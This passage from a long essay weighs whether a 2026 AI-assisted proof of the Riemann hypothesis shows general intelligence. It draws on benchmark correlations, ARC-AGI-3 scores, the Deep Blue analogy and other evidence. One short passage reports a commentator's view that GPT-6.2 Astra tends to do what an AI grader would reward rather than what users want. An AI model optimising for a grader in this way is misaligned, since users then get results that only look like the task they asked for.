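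Krakauer made this correction with real dates. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in each of the five core benchmarks, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.69 to 0.85. After he removed the trend, the average correlation between the benchmarks was 0.71, and the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. He compares the 0.71 with 0.82 before the correction, but a first component of 90% implies an average nearer 0.87 for these five. The correction therefore makes more difference than he suggests, though most of the correlation remains.

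Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, which is not far below the 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. It warns that a wide range of model release dates inflates some of these correlations. One benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

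### Size, shared text and preparing for the test

Model size could have a similar effect to release date, because larger models tend to do better on most tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined 4,395 models on 19 kinds of task, from logical deduction to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters in each model.

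Kearns concludes that the general factor is largely a proxy for size, and proposes a different statistical model in which size affects several separate abilities and these abilities produce the scores, with some allowance for measurement error. The standard analysis had one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. The new analysis has three main factors, which account for 41%, 36% and 14%.

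That is weaker evidence against a general factor than it looks, because the new analysis made two changes. It included size, and it let scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability increases. When Kearns made only the second change, the three factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with both changes. So the curve seems to have split up the general factor, and including size made hardly any difference. Size also accounted for less than half of the variation in the original factor, so it is a poor substitute for that factor. The new model predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis slightly better than an existing method, but the improvement could easily be due to chance.

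Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models on the same public leaderboard and reached a different conclusion. They used the models' answers to individual questions to compare six possible factor structures, and preferred one with a strong general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor increased reliably with model size. The factor specific to competition mathematics depended little on size but a lot on how developers had trained the model after it learned to predict text. By definition, this specific part of a mathematics score does not indicate how high a model is on the general factor.

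Hardy and colleagues propose that researchers test a set of benchmarks as a measuring instrument before trusting its scores. Researchers would find out which abilities the questions measure together, then correct for differences in model size, training and who submitted the model. The correction matters most for the highest scores. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor alone, only one model in the top 1% of the leaderboard stayed in the top 1%. They also warn that many entries are slightly altered copies of a few original models, so thousands of entries provide much less independent evidence than thousands of people would.

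However, it isn't obvious that researchers should remove the effect of size. Unlike a later release date, greater size may itself make a model better at everything. If so, removing the effect of size also removes part of the general ability they are looking for.

Shared training data is harder to correct for. As Krakauer notes, language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A model that has absorbed more of this text will know more mathematics, law and medicine, so its scores in all three will rise together. This is close to Thomson's explanation, with a huge number of separate facts and procedures in place of his small abilities. The resulting correlation helps predict exam results, but it gives little reason to expect success at tasks that people seldom write about.

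Developers also know which benchmarks customers and journalists will look at. A rich company can prepare its model for all of them, and the model will then lead on all of them even if practice for one test never helps with another. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this a "contingent" world, in which developers have to work separately on each ability. Benchmark scores look much the same there as in a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and raising it improves everything.

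Epoch AI found a hint that correlations between scores depend partly on what developers choose to work on. The first component in its data captured about half of the variation in scores. A second, much weaker component separated models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer from models that were good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at the computer-task end were all versions of Claude. Anthropic, which develops Claude, had concentrated on software work, and this had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

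Those versions dated from 2024 and 2025, and by November 2026 Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This could be because Claude's general ability had risen far enough to include advanced mathematics, as in a deep world, or because Anthropic had decided to work on mathematics as well, as in a contingent world.

### Whether intelligence has few dimensions or many

Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias asks a similar question, which he remembers from when he began studying AI in 1984. If developers make an AI superhuman in a few important areas, will it learn nearly everything else much more easily, or will developers have to work hard on each of many areas? He describes this as asking how many dimensions intelligence has.

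Hanson considers two explanations for why some people are smarter than others. Smarter people may have a few better general methods of learning. Or everyone may inherit much the same large library of particular skills, which smarter people's brains apply faster and more reliably. He thinks the second is more likely. He therefore expects that even an AI that rapidly improved itself in mathematics and coding would take decades to spread through the economy, because those improvements wouldn't help it learn most other tasks much faster.

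As evidence, Hanson says that AI has done little to improve most other jobs, and that programmers' total wages have not noticeably risen, though he would expect them to if AI had made programmers much more productive. One of his readers replies that software engineers have recognised the value of AI agents for only about a year, and that the companies adapting to them haven't yet been through an annual hiring plan. That is a good reason not to conclude much from wages yet, but it doesn't show that Hanson is wrong about learning.

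His view of the brain may also suggest that AI is more general than he expects. A language model's closest equivalent to a better brain is a larger network, and Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rises with size. If Claude proved the theorem mainly because it was larger than earlier models, its other abilities should have improved too. There is much less reason to expect that if it succeeded mainly because it had practised more mathematics.

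Hanson's first country can use mathematics to choose people for important jobs because its students all have similar lessons. If a few of them had spent years practising past papers for ten hours a day, their marks would be a much weaker guide to how well they could learn to run a hospital. A heavily trained AI model's mathematics score is a weaker sign of its other abilities for the same reason. Chollet makes the same point about chess programs.

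A fairer comparison would use models of similar size, released within a few months of each other, whose developers had put similar effort into mathematics. Researchers could then check whether the models that scored higher in mathematics also scored higher on an unusual test that no developer had prepared for. Epoch AI suggests checking whether such a test correlates with the general component, but notes that outsiders can't be sure which tests are unusual for a model because they don't know what was in its training data.

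## Comparing performance outside mathematics

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. People now call this Moravec's paradox. If it holds generally, we should expect an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis long before a robot can fold a family's laundry, and the proof would be little evidence of wider ability.

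Moravec thought evolution explained the pattern. Natural selection has been improving the parts of the brain that control perception and movement for about a billion years, and they work so well that people hardly notice using them. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, so people are still clumsy at it. On this account, mathematics feels hard because human brains are bad at it, and it need not be hard for a machine.

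The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has tested the claim on a fair sample of tasks. A hypothetical sample might contain 100 tasks, 25 of each of four kinds: easy for both people and AI, like tic-tac-toe; hard for both, like predicting share prices; easy only for people, like playing soccer; and easy only for AI, like searching the web. In this sample, knowing how hard a task is for people doesn't help predict how hard it is for AI. But researchers rarely discuss the first kind, which is uninteresting, or the second, where there is no hope of success. If they look only at the other two kinds, the paradox seems to hold perfectly.

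Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation, because reasoning may depend on the older abilities instead of being a separate skill. His criticism doesn't rule out the more modest claim in Erdil's *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) that how hard a task is for people is at best weakly correlated with how hard it is for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but took until the 2010s to match people at picking out cats in a photograph. A correlation that weak is a problem for Wang's argument, but it also means Wang's critics can't infer much from an AI's failure at a task people find easy.

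### Five explanations for a failure

An AI that fails at a task may lack the ability to do it, but it may instead lack data, a body, permission or a fair test. Here is how each might spoil its plan for a wedding:

| What is missing | What goes wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | It seats two feuding uncles together, although it has read about the feud | Repeat the task with other guests and a clear brief |
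| Data | Nobody told it about the feud | Tell it and let it try again |
| Body | It can't taste the cake | Have a person taste it and describe it |
| Permission | It may not sign the contract with the venue | Let it choose and have a person sign |
| A fair test | The marker rejects a good plan because it isn't in a spreadsheet | Change the format and see whether the score changes |

Only a missing ability counts directly against general intelligence. The four academics who think AI already has human-level intelligence make this point about bodies. In a passage that Daily Nous quotes, they say that the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that this did not make him less intelligent.

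Failing a task doesn't always show that an ability is missing. The psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that infants under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. Later researchers replied that the infants may know this but forget to search, or be unable to coordinate the movements. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines*, based on a lecture at a 2025 AI conference, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls this the difference between competence and performance. She and her colleagues asked AI models to find the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. When the grids were given as images, the models sometimes stated the right rule but drew the wrong grid because they had misjudged its dimensions.

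Scores can also overstate ability. When models got the same puzzles as text, about 30% of their correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that the designers hadn't intended, compared with about 10% for people. Mitchell's older example is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans had been reading people's expressions, because he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. A similar test for an AI wedding planner would pair it with someone who never hints that a plan is going wrong.

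### Games without instructions

Chollet helped found the ARC Prize Foundation, which released a test of learning in March 2026. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 simple video games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys or click a square, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would not help.

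Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

An AI's score for each level it completes is (h / a)², where h is the number of actions a fairly efficient human needed and a is the number the AI needed. If the human took 10 actions and the AI took 20, the AI scores 25%. An AI that beats the human gets a small bonus. The testers stop an AI after about five times the human number of actions, so one that finished every level just before the cutoff would still score about 4%. In March the best model scored 0.5%, so it finished hardly any levels.

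Scores then rose very quickly:

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| Mid-year | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Mid-year | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the test setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the adapted one also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets long. GPT-5.6 Sol scored low partly because the test was unfair. The same model scored about five times as high when OpenAI ran it with two different settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's view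 that such settings are acceptable if they weren't developed for the test and every customer can use them.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with the help of software written for particular games, after failing it completely without the software. On a game that the programmers hadn't seen, it scored zero with or without the software.

The adapted setup therefore seems fair, and the 100% is a real achievement on a test that Chollet designed to fit his definition of intelligence. In September, GPT-6 Astra had already used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's rules in its own logical shorthand and used that to plan, a method that could work well beyond these games.

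There are two reasons to be cautious about the score. First, it counts only actions in the game, not how much reasoning the model does between them. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while a person could finish each game in roughly 20 minutes. Second, an AI company could have its model practise on thousands of similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 correctly identified which colour each number stood for without being told. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful but not useless.

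Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry in a contest that ended in December scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra did in the standard setup. The winning system was built for the test and can run offline. A score of around 70% therefore doesn't require one of the most capable models.

### Forecasts, research tasks and judgement

Forecasting is much less like mathematics, because no set of axioms determines who will win an election. Metaculus compares teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by about 20 points. This is good evidence that the bots have ability outside formal domains. But the outcome of every forecasting question eventually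 becomes known, so forecasting still fits Yudkowsky's prediction about things that people can test.

AI research includes both tasks that are easy to check and tasks that aren't. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users, even though programming is considered one of AI's strengths.

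The 46% figure covers only the tasks that researchers chose to give the agents. It overstates what agents can do if researchers withheld tasks they expected the agents to fail. The rise from 23% also understates the agents' progress if researchers gave them harder tasks as they improved. Using a fixed set of tasks would avoid both problems, but researchers would have to keep the set secret and replace it when it became too easy.

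Models do worst at judging research. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and compared the answers with experts' labels on 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Even that 60% is weak evidence that the model did better than chance. Tossing a coin for each pair would give a score at least that high about 4% of the time, and picking the best of several models makes a lucky score more likely.

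In November Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly below it, in the same month that it scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Guessing produces below-chance scores half the time, so this result doesn't show that the model prefers bad research. But there was no sign that the large improvement at unfamiliar games had helped.

The obvious explanation is that the model lacks an ability, but it may also lack data. Experts may judge proposals partly by failures they have seen in their own laboratories, many of them unpublished. Researchers could check this by giving a model a few hundred labelled pairs with the experts' reasons and testing it on new pairs. The test may also be imperfect, since people agreed with the labels only about three-quarters of the time.

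Ordinary users have noticed something similar. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He adds that it tends to do what an AI grader would reward, which may not be what the user wanted. Most of the feedback he saw was negative. These are impressions, not measurements, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said the company had more work to do to make its new models nice to work with.

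The same model does well at office tasks that come with detailed instructions. In a test on real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five of its attempts, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). This standard is demanding because a model with an independent 91% chance of being right on each attempt would score only about 62% (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62).

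### Learning to drive

In his 22 November reply to Musk, quoted by NDTV, LeCun said that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. AI developers have billions of hours of training data, he said, but still haven't built a level-5 car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could. He added that no robot comes close to doing what an eight-year-old can do without training, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

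One user answered that the teenager has had 17 years of training. That is fair, because a learner driver already knows that a ball rolling into the road may have a child behind it. But 17 years contain only about 100,000 waking hours, and a billion hours is 10,000 times that. Moravec could have given a better reply, that the teenager also inherits the results of a billion years of evolution. Chollet's definition accounts for what a learner knows at the start, so it matters whether we count that inheritance. Even if we do, a machine without it would still need far more practice than a person to learn a new physical skill.

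Another user replied that driverless cars already carry passengers and drive better than people. Waymo, the largest operator, gives more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, in which Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, but Narayanan, who is sceptical of many claims about AI, also considers driverless cars much safer than human drivers.

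The record is worse in unusual situations. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time in 2026. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* reports that one of them had no fix yet.

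Waymo's cars are no longer allowed on California's freeways because they couldn't respond correctly to a police car blocking the road. Almost any teenager would know not to drive around it. A low injury rate is compatible with such failures, because they are rare and may not hurt anyone. Passengers should care more about the injury rate, but these failures matter more for judging general intelligence.

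However, Waymo's successes and failures are not evidence about Claude, because another company built Waymo's system specifically for driving, and nobody has tried giving Claude 20 hours of driving lessons. LeCun's argument counts against Musk's claim that general superintelligence has arrived, since a superintelligence should be able to learn to drive. It is much weaker against the claim that Claude can do most intellectual work about as well as an educated adult.

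LeCun has a stronger case with robots. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is useful, but a production line presents much the same task all day, so the result doesn't show that the system can handle unfamiliar settings as well as an eight-year-old, who can clear the table in a house they have never visited.

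### How a model can solve hard puzzles and fail easy ones

An uneven profile, often called jagged intelligence, combines great strength on some tasks with weakness on others that people find easy. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Aatish Bhatia (2026) trains a tiny language model on the 15 puzzle to show how such a profile can arise. In this puzzle, the player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame with one gap until they are in order.

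Bhatia wrote each starting board as a string of 16 symbols, followed by the number of the tile that moves at each step and a full stop when the puzzle is solved. A conventional program solved a million random boards, and the model learned to predict the next symbol in those solutions. The model then solved 2,998 of 3,000 test boards that weren't in its training data, nearly always with exactly the moves the program would have made. There are more than ten trillion possible boards, so it can't have memorised the answers.

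Bhatia then gave the model a sliding-tile puzzle that was one move from being solved. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed when the puzzle was already solved and it only had to stop. It had assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

This happened because random boards are almost never easy. Only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so the million training boards probably didn't include any. Every training solution did pass through a board that was one move from the end. The model had learned to make the last move after a long solution, but not when the puzzle started one move from the end.

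People usually learn on easy boards, so a person who can solve hard boards can also solve easy ones. A model may have been trained only on hard boards, so its performance can depend more on how closely a task resembles its training than on how hard the task is. Mitchell describes a similar finding about GPT-4, a far larger model, which made more mistakes when the right answer was an unlikely string of text, even if the task was otherwise equivalent.

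Bhatia's model learned only by imitating a single kind of data. Claude was trained on a very wide range of tasks, many of them by trial and error, so its gaps should be fewer and harder to find. His experiment shows that a model can perform almost perfectly and still fail absurdly, but we can't infer from it how many such failures Claude has.

### Whether the gaps mark a limit

Adding easy boards to the training data would probably fix Bhatia's model, but people disagree about how to interpret such fixes. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a post about models from early 2025, grants that training would fix all the simple failures it describes, including one on a sliding puzzle. It argues that if all of a model's other training didn't prepare it for such simple tasks, it probably can't handle anything truly new. On this view, the failures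 result from an underlying limit that fixing them one at a time doesn't remove.

On the other reading, a gap in an AI's abilities mostly shows that developers haven't worked on it yet. The user who compared LeCun's post to mocking ChatGPT for miscounting the letters in "strawberry" made this argument. Computer vision was a standard example of what machines couldn't do until a breakthrough in about 2012. AI systems went from very poor scores on ARC-AGI-3 to a perfect score in eight months.

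The ARC Prize Foundation combines the two readings. It says that current models can automate any field in which they have enough knowledge and an exact way to check answers, and that companies will therefore automate fields in the order in which the investment pays off. But it considers the models' dependence on knowledge a shortcoming, because people can reason about subjects they know little about. If that is right, the gaps close in the order in which developers work on them because few close without that work.

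The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. GPT-6 Astra's success at private games unlike the public ones suggests a skill that extends beyond what it practiced. The *TASTE* results suggest that models can improve enormously in other areas without getting better at judging research. Mowshowitz says GPT-6.2 Astra is bad at understanding what users want, a problem he thought was in the past. If he is right, gaps can also reopen while developers concentrate on something else.

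Even if every model scored near zero on a fourth version of ARC-AGI when it came out, that might not settle whether success in mathematics shows general intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation designs each version to measure what current models still can't do, so low initial scores partly result from how it chooses the tasks. Narayanan's complaint about Moravec's paradox, that it reflects which tasks researchers choose to consider, applies here too.

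A better comparison would use tasks chosen before anyone knows how models do on them. Researchers could draw 200 at random from a long list of things that people do at work and at home, decide in advance how to mark them, and give them to two successive generations of models and to a group of adults. They could then set apart the tasks that developers had a benchmark for or an obvious commercial reason to train on. If the newer models improved only on those tasks, that would favour the idea of a limit. If they improved nearly as much on the others, then whatever produced the better models, perhaps including practice at mathematics, would be making them more generally intelligent.

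## Testing an analogy before drawing a conclusion from it

Nobody has yet compared AI systems on a random sample of the things people do, so many people judge AI by how much it resembles something familiar. Since September, commentators have compared its mathematical results with a chess computer, enriched uranium and the first satellite. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran observes in a review of *By Parallel Reasoning* that arguments by analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and that people typically use them in fields they don't yet understand well enough to use stronger ones. AI is such a field, so we can't simply ignore analogies, but we can check them.

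### Four steps for checking an analogy

An argument by analogy starts from a familiar case, the source, and draws a conclusion about a less familiar one, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form: the source and target are alike in some known ways, and the source has a further feature, so the target plausibly has it too.

Counting similarities doesn't show whether an argument by analogy is any good. In one deliberately absurd example, swans resemble line segments because "has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules among swans as "has the same length as" does among line segments. In both cases, for instance, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect line segments of the same length to do so.

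In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse suggested listing the features of the source in one column and those of the target beside them. Reading across shows how the two cases are alike, and reading down the source column shows how its features are connected to each other. The argument depends on that connection. Hesse required it to be causal, but Bartha (2009) requires only a clear connection of some kind and reason to think that it could also hold in the target.

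Benjamin Franklin's work on lightning shows why Hesse's rule is too strict. In 1749 he listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and the fact that metals conduct it. Pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity, so he predicted that it would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this attraction, only that the two cases agreed wherever he could compare them. His argument was still good, and he rightly concluded from it that the experiment should be made.

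These ideas lead to a short procedure:

1. Name the source, the target and the exact conclusion.
2. State what produces the outcome in the source, or at least reliably goes with it.
3. Ask whether the same connection holds in the target.
4. List the known differences, and check whether any of them affects that connection.

Courts test analogies in a similar way. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer owed her reasonable care partly because she had no chance to inspect the drink. Another court later applied the principle to a firm whose careless repair had made a lift collapse. But a workman injured by a defective crane could not rely on the principle, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. A crane is much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger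 beer is, but that likeness was irrelevant to why the manufacturer was liable.

A difference between the things being compared can also make the conclusion more likely. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. The warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago is a better candidate for life than Mars today, even though it was less like Antarctica, because cold makes it harder for life to survive.

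An analogy that passes these tests may still show only that an idea is worth investigating, not that it is probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes this distinction, but people often blur it when they use analogies about AI.

### Chess as a test of thought

Chess is good practice for this procedure because people once drew a confident conclusion from it, and the outcome is now known. Ensmenger (2011) recounts in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that many people considered chess the height of human intellect and skill at it a sign of general intelligence. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. He liked chess as a problem because its moves and goal are sharply defined and it is neither trivial nor impossibly hard. He wrote that a solution would force people either to admit that machines can think or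 to narrow what they mean by thinking.

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon had predicted a year earlier that a computer would be world chess champion within a decade. As Boston Review notes, he and Newell put mathematics on the same list of milestones, so chess and mathematics have both served as tests of AI almost from the start.

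Their hope depended on an analogy with human chess masters, from which they concluded that a machine that played equally well would have to think much as people do. A master's strong play seems to come from recognising patterns, picking out a few promising moves and planning ahead, all of which are useful outside chess.

But a machine doesn't have to play that way. Shannon's own article described an alternative, minimax, in which a program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those and so on, down to a fixed depth. It scores each position it reaches, for example by counting the pieces, then works backwards, assuming each player will choose their best move. Suppose the program has two possible moves. After the first, the opponent's replies lead to scores of +3 and −1, and after the second, to +1 and +2. The opponent would answer the first move with the reply that gives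 −1, so the program plays the second, which guarantees at least +1.

No computer can search chess to the end this way. With about 38 legal moves at each of 84 turns, the number of possible lines of play has 133 digits. Even so, a fast enough computer can look far enough ahead to beat anyone. Speed was therefore the difference between people and machines that mattered, because it let a machine manage without most of the selective judgement a person needs. Simon later admitted that he had not foreseen this. He still said the best chess computer was thinking, because it also discarded useless lines of play.

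The connection wasn't very strong in people either. In 2016 the psychologist Alexander Burgoyne and his colleagues combined the available studies and found a correlation of about 0.24 between chess skill and the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the same assumption as Newell, Shaw and Simon in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter speculated that no program devoted only to chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

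He had changed his mind by February 1996, when IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He now thought that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as a plane flies without flapping its wings. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5 to 2.5, according to Chabris's *Brave New Chess World*.

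Hofstadter changed his mind after learning that the link between chess and thought doesn't hold in machines, which is a relevant reason even if someone might call the change an example of the AI effect. He then said that music and literature do require a soul. This is the same argument with music and literature in place of chess, and it needs the same check, because a machine might be able to write a good poem without doing it the way people do.

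Deep Blue was extremely narrow. Davis, a computer scientist, pointed out that it couldn't answer "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop on a black square could reach a white one. (A bishop can't, because it only moves diagonally.) Its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), attributed its success to a chip designed for searching chess positions, many processors working in parallel, deeper searches of selected lines, a complex formula for scoring positions and a database of grandmasters' games. Apart from the parallel processing, little of this would help with anything except chess or a similar game.

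In a 1997 magazine feature written with the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, Simon and Toshinori Munakata expected powerful applications to follow (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata). Ensmenger, however, concludes that computer chess produced few fundamental insights, and that the pursuit of tournament wins distracted researchers from more productive work. Deep Blue's win also came sooner than experts had expected. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) recalls telling his students only a year earlier that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. He was badly wrong about chess, but his mistake was no reason to expect machines to be good at anything else.

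### Whether the Riemann proof resembles Deep Blue

On 22 November 2026 Marcus wrote that it felt to him rather like Deep Blue's victory, an amazing use of brute force for a special purpose that hardly generalised. Hesse's columns make the comparison easier to judge:

| | Deep Blue in 1997 | Claude and the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Can a program check the result? | Yes, by the rules of chess | Yes, with Lean |
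| How did the system get its skill? | Engineers built in chess knowledge and a fast search | Training on text, then on many kinds of task |
| What help did it have? | Grandmasters' advice before the match | Lean, Mathlib and guidance from Alpöge |
| What else could it do? | Nothing | Write, program and answer questions |
| Did the success spread to other fields? | Hardly | This is the question |

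Whether Deep Blue is a good analogy for Claude depends on why its success at chess didn't extend to other tasks. One possible reason is that its chips and scoring formula were made for chess. Claude has nothing equivalent, so the analogy fails if this was the whole reason. The other possible reason is that Deep Blue's method needed a formal domain. Mathematics is also a formal domain, so the analogy is good if this was the main reason.

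AlphaZero helps to separate the two reasons. In 2017 Google DeepMind gave this single learning program the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but no human knowledge of how to play them well. It reached a superhuman level at all three after separate training in each. Removing the chess-specific parts was therefore enough to extend success from one board game to others, and AlphaProof later used a similar approach successfully for proofs. But none of these systems could do anything outside a formal domain. This suggests that both reasons were real, and the second supports Marcus.

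However, it supports Marcus only about the method. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude could already do many other things before the proof. Marcus explicitly claims only that it isn't obvious that whatever Alpöge did is as general as many people hope. That is compatible with Claude being a broad system whose mathematical skill came mostly from practice at mathematics.

Language models can be almost the reverse of Deep Blue, able to discuss Kasparov's career fluently but worse at chess than an amateur. In *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), 13 models played more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. These were older models, and newer ones may play much better. Extra training on chess greatly improved a small model, which fits the view that these systems are good at tasks they have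 been trained on.

"Brute force" is the weakest part of the comparison. Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second. Nobody could find a 17-million-line proof with a similar search, trying possible lines in turn, so Claude had to suggest promising ideas, such as how many theta lifts to chain together. It may also have needed an enormous number of attempts, but without a count of the failures, Marcus can't show that Claude succeeded mainly by making many attempts rather than by selecting good ones.

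He had been more cautious six weeks earlier. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's new system could be a legitimate step towards AGI or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data with no generality at all. OpenAI had disclosed too little about its training for anyone to tell which. Anthropic's announcement also disclosed too little about training, although it made Alpöge's role clear.

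The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also drew a comparison with Deep Blue, but reached a different conclusion. Scientific American quotes him as calling OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", meaning a turning point for mathematics. He and Marcus can both be right, since Buckmaster's conclusion is about the field in which the machine succeeded and Marcus's is about all the others. Buckmaster's analogy passes the test fairly well, because chess programs kept improving after 1997 as computers got faster and programmers found better methods, and both are still happening in mathematics. His comparison is limited, though, because chess players mainly want to win, while the 25 Fields medallists who objected to AI companies' use of famous problems want above all to understand.

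### Uranium enriched to 15%

Yudkowsky draws a more careful conclusion from his uranium comparison than its imagery suggests. In the post that Zvi quotes, he accepts that someone could say the company's uranium is "not immediately deadly right now". He worries that the same production line could later make something that is immediately deadly, and that nobody can predict how soon.

This worry is well founded for uranium, the source of the analogy, because 15% enrichment is much closer to weapons-grade than it sounds. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. To reach 15% while keeping those seven, a plant must remove about 953 of the other atoms, leaving 40. To reach 90%, which is weapons-grade, it only has to remove about 39 more. Removing the last atoms takes more effort per atom, but by the standard measure of enrichment work,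 a plant that has reached 15% has already done nearly nine-tenths of the work needed for 90%.

This works for uranium because a single number measures progress, a single process raises it, and we know from physics roughly where the danger begins. AI has no such number, so a model that has proved the Riemann hypothesis might be nine-tenths of the way to something catastrophic, or one-tenth, and we can't use the comparison with uranium to find out which.

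Zvi quotes another comparison with the same problem. Dave Kasten likens doubters to someone who asks whether people can land on the Moon while Sputnik, the first satellite, is beeping overhead. In 1957 an engineer could calculate what remained to be done. A rocket had to reach about 8 kilometres a second to put a satellite into orbit and about 11 to send something to the Moon. The landing still took another twelve years and a vast government programme.

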